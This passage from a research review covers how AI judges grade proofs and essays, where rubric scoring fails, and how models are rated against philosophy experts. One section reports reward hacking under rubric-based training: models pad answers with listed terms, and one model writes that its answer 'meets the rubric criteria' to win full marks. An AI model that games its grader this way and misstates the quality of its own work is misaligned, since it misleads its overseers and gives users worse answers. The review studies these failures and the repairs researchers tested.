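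This suggests that presentation helped the flawed proofs, but nobody rewrote them in a plainer style to see whether their marks fell. ProofGrader wasn't lenient overall, since it overrated 10.8% of proofs by more than a point and underrated 12.2%. Some of the underrated proofs made a false start before giving a valid argument, and others skipped a trivial step that the experts overlooked.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) came closer to isolating what makes reasoning persuasive. They had AI judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct, either with or without the reasoning behind them. In one set, where 23.2% of the answers were correct, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it,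 and its verdicts became more accurate. But every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning.

The researchers then added four statements that had nothing to do with the question, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days". In other versions they made the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of answers that three of the judges accepted, from a sample in which 44.8% were correct:

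| Change to the reasoning | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| True statements at the start | 61.0% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| False statements at the start | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| True statements at the end | 86.0% | 39.2% | 1.8% |
| False statements at the end | 76.2% | 36.2% | 10.0% |

Irrelevant statements made all three judges reject more answers, even when the statements were true. Making them false had a smaller and less consistent effect, and GPT-4o accepted more answers when the statements at the start were false. The irrelevant statements disrupt the connection between one sentence and the next. Tu and colleagues describe this as disrupting fluency, though each statement is fluent on its own.

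That may help explain why missing steps are hard to spot. A judge that recognises bad reasoning by its interruptions would notice an irrelevant sentence but overlook a missing step if it leaves no visible break. However, the experiment didn't test missing steps, and the judges had to answer without working through the problem first, which may have made them easier to sway.

### Treating a fatal flaw as a minor one

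A judge can notice a problem and still misjudge how much it matters. In one of ProofGrader's cases, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that a certain function is never negative. There are simple counterexamples, so the whole method fails. According to Ma and colleagues, ProofGrader often treats a false claim like this as one that merely needs more justification, and gives partial credit for the rest. (The next section covers how rubrics add up such marks.)

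In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts marked more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at university level on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 meant a complete proof with small gaps in the explanation and 0.25 meant a fundamental failure of logic. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

One problem was about plane graphs, which consist of points joined by lines that don't cross. The dual of such a graph has one point for each region of the original. If the original is connected, the dual's regions also match the original's points one to one. The AI-written proofs assumed this match and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. Without that requirement, the match can fail. For example, two separate triangles have six points in total, but their dual has only five regions.

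Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts took marks off for missing assumptions, while the model judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs, meaning that they gave them at least 0.9. These are the results for three of the judges:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Share passed of those the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
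| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed two-fifths of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, so it looks well calibrated if we compare only the overall pass rates.

These figures don't show whether a judge missed a flaw or saw it and thought it minor. Partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were still too lenient when they could only pass or fail a proof. Formatting seems to have had a small effect on some judges. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to favour proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

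A stricter rubric didn't help GPT-5.2 Pro either. The correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.69 with a general rubric and 0.67 with one that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignored the extra instructions. But the experts had used the general rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one might also have agreed with them less.

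### When the evidence is somewhere else

Sometimes a judge can't find the fault because it isn't visible in the text it is given. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

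The judge had no way to know that the passages contained prices, and the cautious reply would have been right if they hadn't. A more capable judge has the same problem. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on claims that people had already checked against source documents. Each judge's score was the average of the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the sources and 78% to 80% with them.

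Extra material can also make a judge worse. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, showing a judge a news article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that are justified), but adding a correct reference summary wiped out 82% of that gain. There are many good ways to summarise an article, and a judge may treat a difference from the reference as an error. A model answer to an essay question might cause the same problem, though this experiment didn't include essays.

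An incomplete reference is another risk. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to find answers that cited an out-of-date internet standard. The judges could see the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards. In some runs they also got a record of which standards were still in force. For 24 of the outdated standards, the researchers removed the replacement from the record, so the old standard appeared current.

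| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges had the evidence but mostly accepted the record. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the missing steps it had begun to overlook, but some false alarms also returned.

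A marking scheme that leaves out an important requirement could have a similar effect when essays are judged, by giving the judge a reason to stop looking. There is weak evidence for this from mathematics. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' marking schemes with newly generated ones, the average error of a single run of o3 rose from 0.96 points to about 1.2.

### Wrong steps and missing steps

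Mittal and Arike (2026) report the most encouraging results, in *C2-Faith*. They had a language model replace one step in each of 450 correct maths solutions with a plausible but illogical version. When three AI judges saw the new step and everything before it, all three caught the fault in 79.8% of cases, and each judge individually caught more.

The judges then had to find the bad step in the full solution. The researchers also ran both tests on the original solutions, to count false alarms:

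| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One step at a time* | | | |
| Flagged the illogical step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Flagged the original, correct step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| *Full solution* | | | |
| Reported an error when there was one | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Identified the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reported an error when there was none | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

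The judges did well when given the step to check. When judging full solutions, GPT-4.1 reported an error in 89.3% of the flawed ones, but also in more than half of the correct ones. Even when it was right that a solution was flawed, it often identified the wrong step.

Those figures are for steps that were wrong. To test for missing steps, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the average ratings were still 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 from o4-mini. GPT-4.1's average was 2.17 when it could see the original solution and the deleted steps. The judges lowered their ratings as more steps were deleted, but not by enough.

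This comparison has two weaknesses. The reference ratings came from a model instead of people. Also, because the deletions were random, some of the missing steps may have been too obvious for a reader to need, in which case a high rating was fair.

A judge can point to the right place in an answer without understanding the fault. Shah and colleagues therefore counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge said that a newer standard had replaced it. They also included answers that cited the same standard at a date when it was still current. In a pilot, one open-weight model objected to almost every old citation, even when the standard was current at the time, so it would have scored very well on a test that counted only objections.

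Doddapaneni and colleagues found that a judge may explain a flaw correctly but still not lower the mark. A test of whether judges can handle logical gaps should therefore record separately whether the judge notices the gap, locates it, explains it correctly and lowers the mark.

### Would today's judges do better?

Stronger models are probably better judges, at least in mathematics. When Ma and colleagues gave judges no reference solution or marking scheme, GPT-4o overrated proofs by an average of 2.6 points out of 7, GPT-5 by 1.0 and o3 by 0.9. None of these experiments on marking proofs used the strongest models of late 2026, which are much better at mathematics than the judges above.

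Without help, o3 overrated proofs by 1.4 points on problems it couldn't solve itself. On problems it could solve, it gave lower marks without help than with it. This fits the idea that a judge needs to understand a problem to see what a proof leaves out. But o3's unaided marks were generally too high for bad proofs and too low for good ones, and the problems it couldn't solve probably had more bad proofs. The pattern may therefore have less to do with o3's own ability than it seems.

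Making judges more capable won't prevent every oversight. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 caught almost every outdated citation when they had only the texts, but missed most when they had a misleading record.

### What changes in an essay

A proof is supposed to include every step that isn't routine, but even mathematicians leave some steps out. Gonzalez and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs in complex analysis about 0.15 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than experts did. They think this is because experts accept standard steps without seeing them written out. In combinatorics, however, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave at least 0.3 points more than the experts.

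Deciding what a writer may leave out is harder in an essay than in the logic puzzles. The judge has to fill in the missing premises that an informed doubter would grant, and object to any other missing premise. The puzzles don't test this, since every rule in them is true by definition.

Prose may also be harder to check than symbols. In *C2-Faith*, the illogical steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols on average than the ones it missed. The missed steps more often used phrases like "let" and "just need", which can sound reasonable but give the judge little to verify. This is only a correlation within maths problems, but a judge can check almost nothing in an essay by calculation.

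Version A of the invented account of Harnwick's guild blames the printing press for the guild's decline. A judge trained on accounts of printing putting scribes out of work elsewhere may find this conclusion plausible and supply the missing premise, that nothing else could have caused the decline. The headcounts and citations also make the passage look complete. Or the judge may write that the writer "could have considered other causes" and take off only one mark, as if the omission were minor.

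A judge can tell that Version A never rules out other causes, even though the passage doesn't mention the plague that struck the town in 1489. Missing context can explain why a judge overlooks a false statement about a source, but not why it overlooks a gap like this one, which it can detect from the passage alone.

One way to test a judge on essays would be to delete two things, one at a time, from the better-argued Version B. The first is a sentence that version could include, saying that the guild rolls list all the master scribes in the town, which most readers would assume anyway. The second is the comparison with Costerby, which the conclusion depends on. A good judge should give the same mark without the sentence and a lower mark without the comparison. If it lowers the mark both times, it is demanding premises that most readers don't need. If it lowers the mark neither time, it may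 be supplying the missing comparison itself. Asking it to write out the premise that connects the evidence to the conclusion would help show whether it had noticed that one was missing.

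## Why can an analysis with a logical gap still score well on a rubric?

Most rubrics add up marks for separate criteria, so strength on one makes up for failure on another. This is usually called compensatory scoring. A judge can therefore notice a missing step, take off a fair number of marks for it, and still give the essay a higher total than a better-argued one.

### Marking the two guild passages

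Suppose a teacher has a judge mark the two invented accounts of Harnwick's guild on five criteria, worth 20 points each:

| Criterion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 19 | 15 |
| Evidence | 17 | 15 |
| Structure | 18 | 14 |
| Style | 19 | 12 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 81 | 74 |

The marks are invented too, but none is unreasonable. Version A has a clear thesis, three citations and vivid prose, while Version B is plain and cautious. The judge gives Version A only 8 for reasoning because it never rules out other causes. Version A still wins by 7 points, because it trails by 10 on reasoning but leads by 17 on the other four criteria combined.

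How much would reasoning have to count before Version B won? Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to reasoning, with the rest split equally among the other criteria. On those four, Version A averages 18.25 and Version B averages 14. Version B wins when:

14(1 − *w*) + 18*w* > 18.25(1 − *w*) + 8*w*

10*w* > 4.25(1 − *w*)

*w* > 4.25 ÷ 14.25 ≈ 0.30

So reasoning needs about 30% of the weight, but it has only 20%. Longer rubrics can make this worse, because with ten equally weighted criteria, reasoning counts for just 10% if only one of them tests it.

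A criterion can also have less influence than its stated weight suggests. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may leave a wider gap between the scores of good and bad work on some criteria than on others, so criteria with equal weights contribute unequally to the total. Suppose a cautious judge gives Version A 12 for reasoning and Version B 15. The judge has ranked their reasoning correctly, but reasoning would now need about 59% of the weight for Version B to win.

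Changing the weights doesn't always help, though. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdict on each fixed and varied only how the scores were weighted and combined. No scheme was consistently better, and with one judge the more elaborate weighting raised accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points. One likely reason is that the better text usually wins on most criteria, so almost any weighting will pick it. Weights matter when the criteria conflict, as they do here.

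Some rubrics list criteria without weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that such a rubric doesn't determine a winner if each text is better on at least one criterion, because some weightings favour one text and some the other. They gave six small and mid-sized open-weight models the result on each criterion and told them to call these conflicts undecided and not to decide by majority. The judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases a judge chose the same text after the two swapped places, and that text had always won more criteria. If a judge counts criteria this way, Version A beats Version B four to one.

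Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke a rubric's rule for settling a trade-off (2 times in 9,720). But when the rubric had no such rule, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner without stating the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

A teacher doesn't have to settle on an exact weight to avoid this. If a history department agrees that reasoning should count for between 35% and 50%, Version B wins at every weight in that range. If it can only agree on 20% to 50%, the winner depends on the exact weight, and somebody has to decide.

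### A real total, taken apart

In the Korean study by Park and Han, spelling and formality accounted for 45% of the AI essays' 18-point lead over the students' essays. The rubric gave half of its points to expression, while the national framework that the markers had consulted gives it 10 points out of 45. The students did better on natural Korean phrasing and on creative content, where they averaged 4.44 points against 0.56 to 2.78 for the four AI models. Together, these two advantages reduced the AI essays' lead by only about 4 points.

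The weights don't explain the whole result, because the AI essays also got higher marks for evidence and paragraph structure and stayed ahead under the other weightings Park and Han tried. The gap was much smaller at high-school level (8.6 points) than at elementary level (24.8), but there were only two student essays at each level. The three markers had helped write the rubric after learning which practice essays were AI-written, and they agreed poorly on creativity. So the study is better evidence of how this total arose than of whether AI writes better essays than Korean pupils.

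### Gates

A gate is a rule that caps the total when an essay fails one essential criterion. Suppose an essay can't score more than 50 if its reasoning mark is below 10. Version A's total then falls from 81 to 50, however strong its style and citations, and Version B wins with 74.

The drawback is that a small difference near the threshold can change the total a lot. If Version A had got 9 for reasoning, its total would be cut from 82 to 50. With 10, it would keep all 83 points. A difference of 33 points from one mark is a problem because a judge's marks may vary from run to run.

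There is some evidence that rules preventing strengths from offsetting failures improve rubric scoring. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), a language model judged the criteria, and a fixed procedure outside the model combined the judgments using rules that included some of this kind. The steps were separated because a model given such rules in its prompt may not apply them. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method gave exactly the reference score more often than a weighted sum did on all four datasets. The rules against offsetting were only part of the system, so they may not account for all of the improvement.

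A gate also has to test the right thing. The essay *How Evaluation Proxies Can Displace Professional Judgment* reproduces an old rubric for an assignment on a court case. Under that rubric, an answer with no references gets 0, and a reference without a page or paragraph number doesn't count. No criterion covers whether the student's explanation of the verdict follows from the documents. The essay presents no data on how graders use the rubric, but a student could pass the gate with accurate page numbers and a bad argument.

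### When a good impression raises the reasoning mark

So far the judge has marked each criterion fairly. Now suppose Version A's polish creates a halo effect, and the judge gives its reasoning 14 instead of 8. Version A's total rises to 87. Its deficit on reasoning is now only 4 points, so Version B wins when:

4*w* > 4.25(1 − *w*)

*w* > 4.25 ÷ 8.25 ≈ 0.52

Reasoning would have to count for more than all the other criteria combined. The gate doesn't help either, because a mark of 14 is a pass. Both the weighting and the gate depend on an accurate mark for reasoning.

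Older models showed signs of a strong halo effect. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared how 37 German teachers and five AI models marked 20 school essays on ten criteria. According to a later summary from the Technical University of Munich, *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave an essay nearly the same mark on every criterion, while the newer o1 distinguished more between criteria, as the teachers did. The teachers cared most about whether the plot made sense and how good the main section was, whereas GPT-4 often gave higher marks for smooth wording and a tidy layout.

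Students who write well often reason well too, so similar marks across criteria don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of twelve AI essay graders tried to allow for this by measuring how closely a grader's marks on different criteria correlate after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity. A correlation of 0 would mean no halo effect.

Sunkavalli had registered the comparison with trained human markers before collecting the data. The judges averaged 0.26 and the humans 0.15, which just passed the threshold set in advance. But the judges had marked Brazilian essays and the humans American ones, on different criteria. When the judges marked the same American essays as the humans, the result reversed:

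| Essay set | Typical judge | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human marker on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, because the second comparison was not planned in advance and the statistic changes greatly depending on how it is calculated. The same human markers had scored between 0 and 0.26 on this statistic in the first analysis. So there is good evidence that AI judges' marks for different criteria aren't fully independent, but no good evidence that AI judges are worse than people in this respect.

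Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the effect from 0.31 to 0.16 for the typical judge and reduced it in five of the six judges tested. It can't remove the effect completely, because a judge asked only about reasoning still has to read Version A's prose.

None of these studies shows that style in particular raises the mark for reasoning. The judge's impression of the argument could also affect the mark for style.

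### When the verdict doesn't follow from the marks

A judge that gives both separate marks and an overall verdict may not base the verdict on the marks. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare AI answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They fitted formulas to predict each judge's verdicts from its five marks. For GPT-4o-mini, 26% of the variation in verdicts remained unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% when it reasoned first and up to 90% when it didn't.

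Some of that variation may be legitimate, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject. The weights could properly differ between a coding question and a medical one, and a single formula for all questions would miss this. But a reader who saw only DeepSeek's five marks could not have confidently inferred its verdict. A teacher can avoid this problem by computing the total from the separate marks, though high marks on some criteria can then offset a low mark on another.

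Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five marks carried little more information than one. All four AI judges are now old models.

### Criteria that test only whether something is there

Many criteria, such as "discusses counterarguments", require only that an essay contain something, however weak it is. Version A could meet this one by adding a single sentence: "Some writers have blamed other causes, but the evidence plainly favours the press." A judge that gave credit for this would be applying the criterion correctly, even though the essay would not explain what the other causes were or why the evidence counts against them. A better criterion would be "explains why the evidence favours this cause over its most plausible rival", which Version B meets by comparing Harnwick with Costerby.

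Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, are common because they are easy to write and check. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics. Presence criteria had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or penalise something that shouldn't be there had 8.6%.

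Vague criteria can also let errors go unpenalized. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one gets full marks. Another rubric in the paper checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia loses no marks.

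Judges also give credit when an answer doesn't meet the stated criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In 33% of them, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. A single criterion such as "explains the decline and rules out other causes" makes this mistake more likely. In another 18%, the judge credited a claim the answer never made, and in 17%, the answer made the claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. The last two errors resemble filling in a missing premise for the writer.

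*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more extreme version, "Vacuous Credit", in which the judge gives a high mark for reassurances or generic advice when the required content is absent. In some cases the mark stayed high even after the researchers deleted the passage that supposedly earned it.

### What happens when models train on rubric scores

AI developers also use rubric scores to train models on tasks that have no answer key. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a judge checks each one against the criteria. The score is usually a weighted sum:

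score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A common training method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the model shifts toward writing answers like the one that scored 0.6. Over many questions, this amounts to an automated search for whatever scores well. A loophole in the rubric that a few students might find by chance can therefore end up in nearly every answer.

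In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions, using scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The scores from both judges rose at first, but those Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

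The model was getting better at earning high scores from its own judge, GPT-4o-mini, while its other score fell. Consistently lenient grading by GPT-4o-mini could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why they moved in opposite directions.

A stronger training judge reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because the rubric itself may leave things out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed with a panel of leading models on 92% of criteria. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained model's medical answers with those from before training. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

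After training, the answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. They were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This would be expected if nine-tenths of the rubric's weight rewards saying things, though the researchers note that their evidence on the cause is only correlational.

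*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly attributes the problem to adding up points for separate rubric items. In its medical experiment, training raised a small model's score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's score on separate criteria written by doctors, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters.

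The researchers showed where the incentive came from by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the score changed. They calculated the score as an ordinary weighted sum, and also with the same criteria in groups that earn credit only if every criterion in the group is met.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
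| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Rewording an answer alone moved the score by about one point, so the weighted sum barely changed when the most important advice was lost. Adding a specific term raised the score far more. The equivalent in a history essay would be to name the plague of 1489 without saying whether it matters, and to leave out the comparison with Costerby.

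Answers exploit a rubric most blatantly when they assert their own quality. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked a trained model to derive a physics formula. In its answer, the model claimed that the derivation was presented, that it ran to at least 7,000 words, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which set out actual formulas, got 0.648.

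By the end of training, 75.2% of the first model's answers contained language of this kind. When the researchers told the same judge to re-mark those answers and give no credit for mere claims of success, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The model had probably learned to make such claims in its first stage of training, when it imitated answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric. Another model, whose first stage used feedback on its own answers instead, made such claims in only 1.7% of cases, and its score barely changed when the judge re-marked its answers.

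In all these experiments, the "independent" measure was another AI judge, sometimes with criteria written by doctors, and no panel of people marked the final answers. The experiments also covered medicine and science, so the results may not apply to writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's in at least 98% of comparisons. The writing may have improved, or the judges may have liked the same polish that the rubric rewarded.

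### Repairs that researchers have tested

*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion is no longer rewarded every time. All the answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. With about half the criteria left out, Claude's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science.

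With random omission of criteria, scores still fell after their peak, by 16.4 points on science compared with 21.5 without it. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, and the researchers ran each version only once. Omitting similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion can still reward the same trick.

Another repair, which Wang and colleagues used for their final comparisons, is to require the judge to quote the passage that meets each content criterion, and to check that the quotation appears in the answer. A bare claim of success can't meet a criterion this way if the judge follows its instructions. However, they didn't compare marking with and without quotations, so the fall from 0.830 to 0.404 shows only the effect of telling the judge to ignore such claims.

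A judge also can't establish that an argument holds together by quoting from it. If asked whether Version A explains why the guild declined, a judge could quote "First came the press; then came the ruin." That line does appear in the text, but it gives only the order of events and doesn't explain how the press led to the ruin.

Ordinary training lowered the medical model's score on the doctors' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. The all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of that loss without any change to the rubric's wording. Adding conditions under which a group fails, such as delaying urgent care, brought the score to 36.8. But having the judge give one mark for the whole checklist recovered almost 40% of the loss, so all-or-nothing groups aren't the only way to stop easy criteria from making up for a missed decision.

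Rubric Armor repairs the rubric before anyone uses it. One AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a judge confirms that the answer is bad, and another agent revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, grading with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. A teacher could do this by hand by writing the worst essay that would still get full marks, then revising the rubric to catch it.

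### What rubrics improve

A single overall mark can have most of the same faults, and it makes them harder to see. If the teacher had only Version A's overall mark of 81, she wouldn't know that its reasoning got 8 out of 20. Park and Han could trace the gap they found to spelling and formality only because the markers had scored 16 criteria separately.

A marking standard can also make judges agree more closely. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 mark answers to open questions from Taiwanese national exams. Reliability is the share of variation in marks that comes from the answers instead of differences between judges. It was 0.880 with the official answer and the full criteria, and 0.888 with the official answer alone. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and the average mark rose by 7% of full marks.

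The official answer accounted for nearly all of the effect, so the experiment supports model answers more strongly than lists of criteria. With the full standard, Lin found no preference for longer answers, and more expensive judges gave almost the same marks as cheap ones. The experiment had no human markers for comparison, but the judges gave blank papers zero every time and the official answers 99% on average.

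Most essays have to be judged without an official answer, and Lin never tested the criteria that way. On six questions whose examiners had published no criteria, the judges gave all the answers much the same mark, with a spread about a fifth as wide as on the other questions. But most of those six asked for free-form writing, so either the missing criteria or the type of task could explain the narrower spread.

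## How well do judges rate arguments that have no agreed answer?

AI judges are more consistent when given an official answer, but many essay questions can't have one. Philosophers still disagree about whether people have free will and whether the right action is always the one with the best consequences. They can still agree that a particular objection to one of these views is weak. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this idea to build LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which tests whether AI judges rate objections the way experts do.

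### Rating objections instead of conclusions

One of their examples is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. One critic could object that it clashes with our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one. Another could object that it breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that the first objection is more central, and that the second hardly matters if the utilitarian was discussing only finite cases.

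Each item in LMCA has a position text that states or defends a view, a critique of that text, and expert ratings of the critique. The position texts come from sources such as books, blogs and student coursework, and they cover ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The original paper, dated September 2025, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions by August 2026.

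### Seven ratings

The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the expert asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what it is arguing? |
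| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Multiplying a critique's strength by its centrality gives the share by which it should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. Suppose a critic proves that Harnwick's first press stood on a different street from the one Version A names. The critique has a strength of 1, but its centrality is 0 because nothing in the argument depends on the street, so the product is 0.

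Multiplying the centrality and strength ratings also gets around a common ambiguity about which claim a critique targets. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an "extremely important" test. It does fail the test, but the test hardly matters. One expert might think the critique targets the claim that approval voting passes every important test, and rate it 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another might think it targets the claim that approval voting passes this particular test, and rate it 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. The product is 0.1 either way. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they compare only the products.

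The experts start the overall rating from this product, then adjust it for things like insight, clarity and errors. A clear critique that refutes nothing therefore still gets a low overall rating, whereas a rubric that adds up marks could give it a higher one.

The experts' instructions also give a critique no extra strength for stating its conclusion more confidently or pointing out that most philosophers agree with it. But good writing can raise an overall rating from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation in rambling, error-filled prose may get only 0.5. A judge that matched the experts exactly would therefore give some credit for presentation.

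### An objection that sounds right

Many philosophers hold that facts about how things are can never, by themselves, prove what anyone ought to do. One position text in LMCA claims to have found a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports a belief, though the critique sounds right because the word is there. Someone who thinks Bertie has no such duty can still accept the premise, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in them.

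Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. They all gave it full marks for centrality, clarity and sticking to one issue, and found no dead weight. A simple average of Cooper's other six ratings, with the lack of dead weight counted as a merit, would have given an overall rating of 0.67.

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the critique 0.9. It noted that the premise describes someone's belief, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and that this is a well-known fallacy. It may have matched the critique to a familiar objection without checking that the objection applied, much as a judge may fill in a missing step in a proof. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, where the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that putting examples in the prompt prevented some of these failures.

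A better critique in the dataset attacks the second premise. The argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument doesn't start from facts alone. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. The objection in both critiques is that a premise contains a hidden "ought", and they differ mainly in which premise that is. A judge that rates objections by how they sound would struggle to tell the two apart.

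### How close do models come to the experts?

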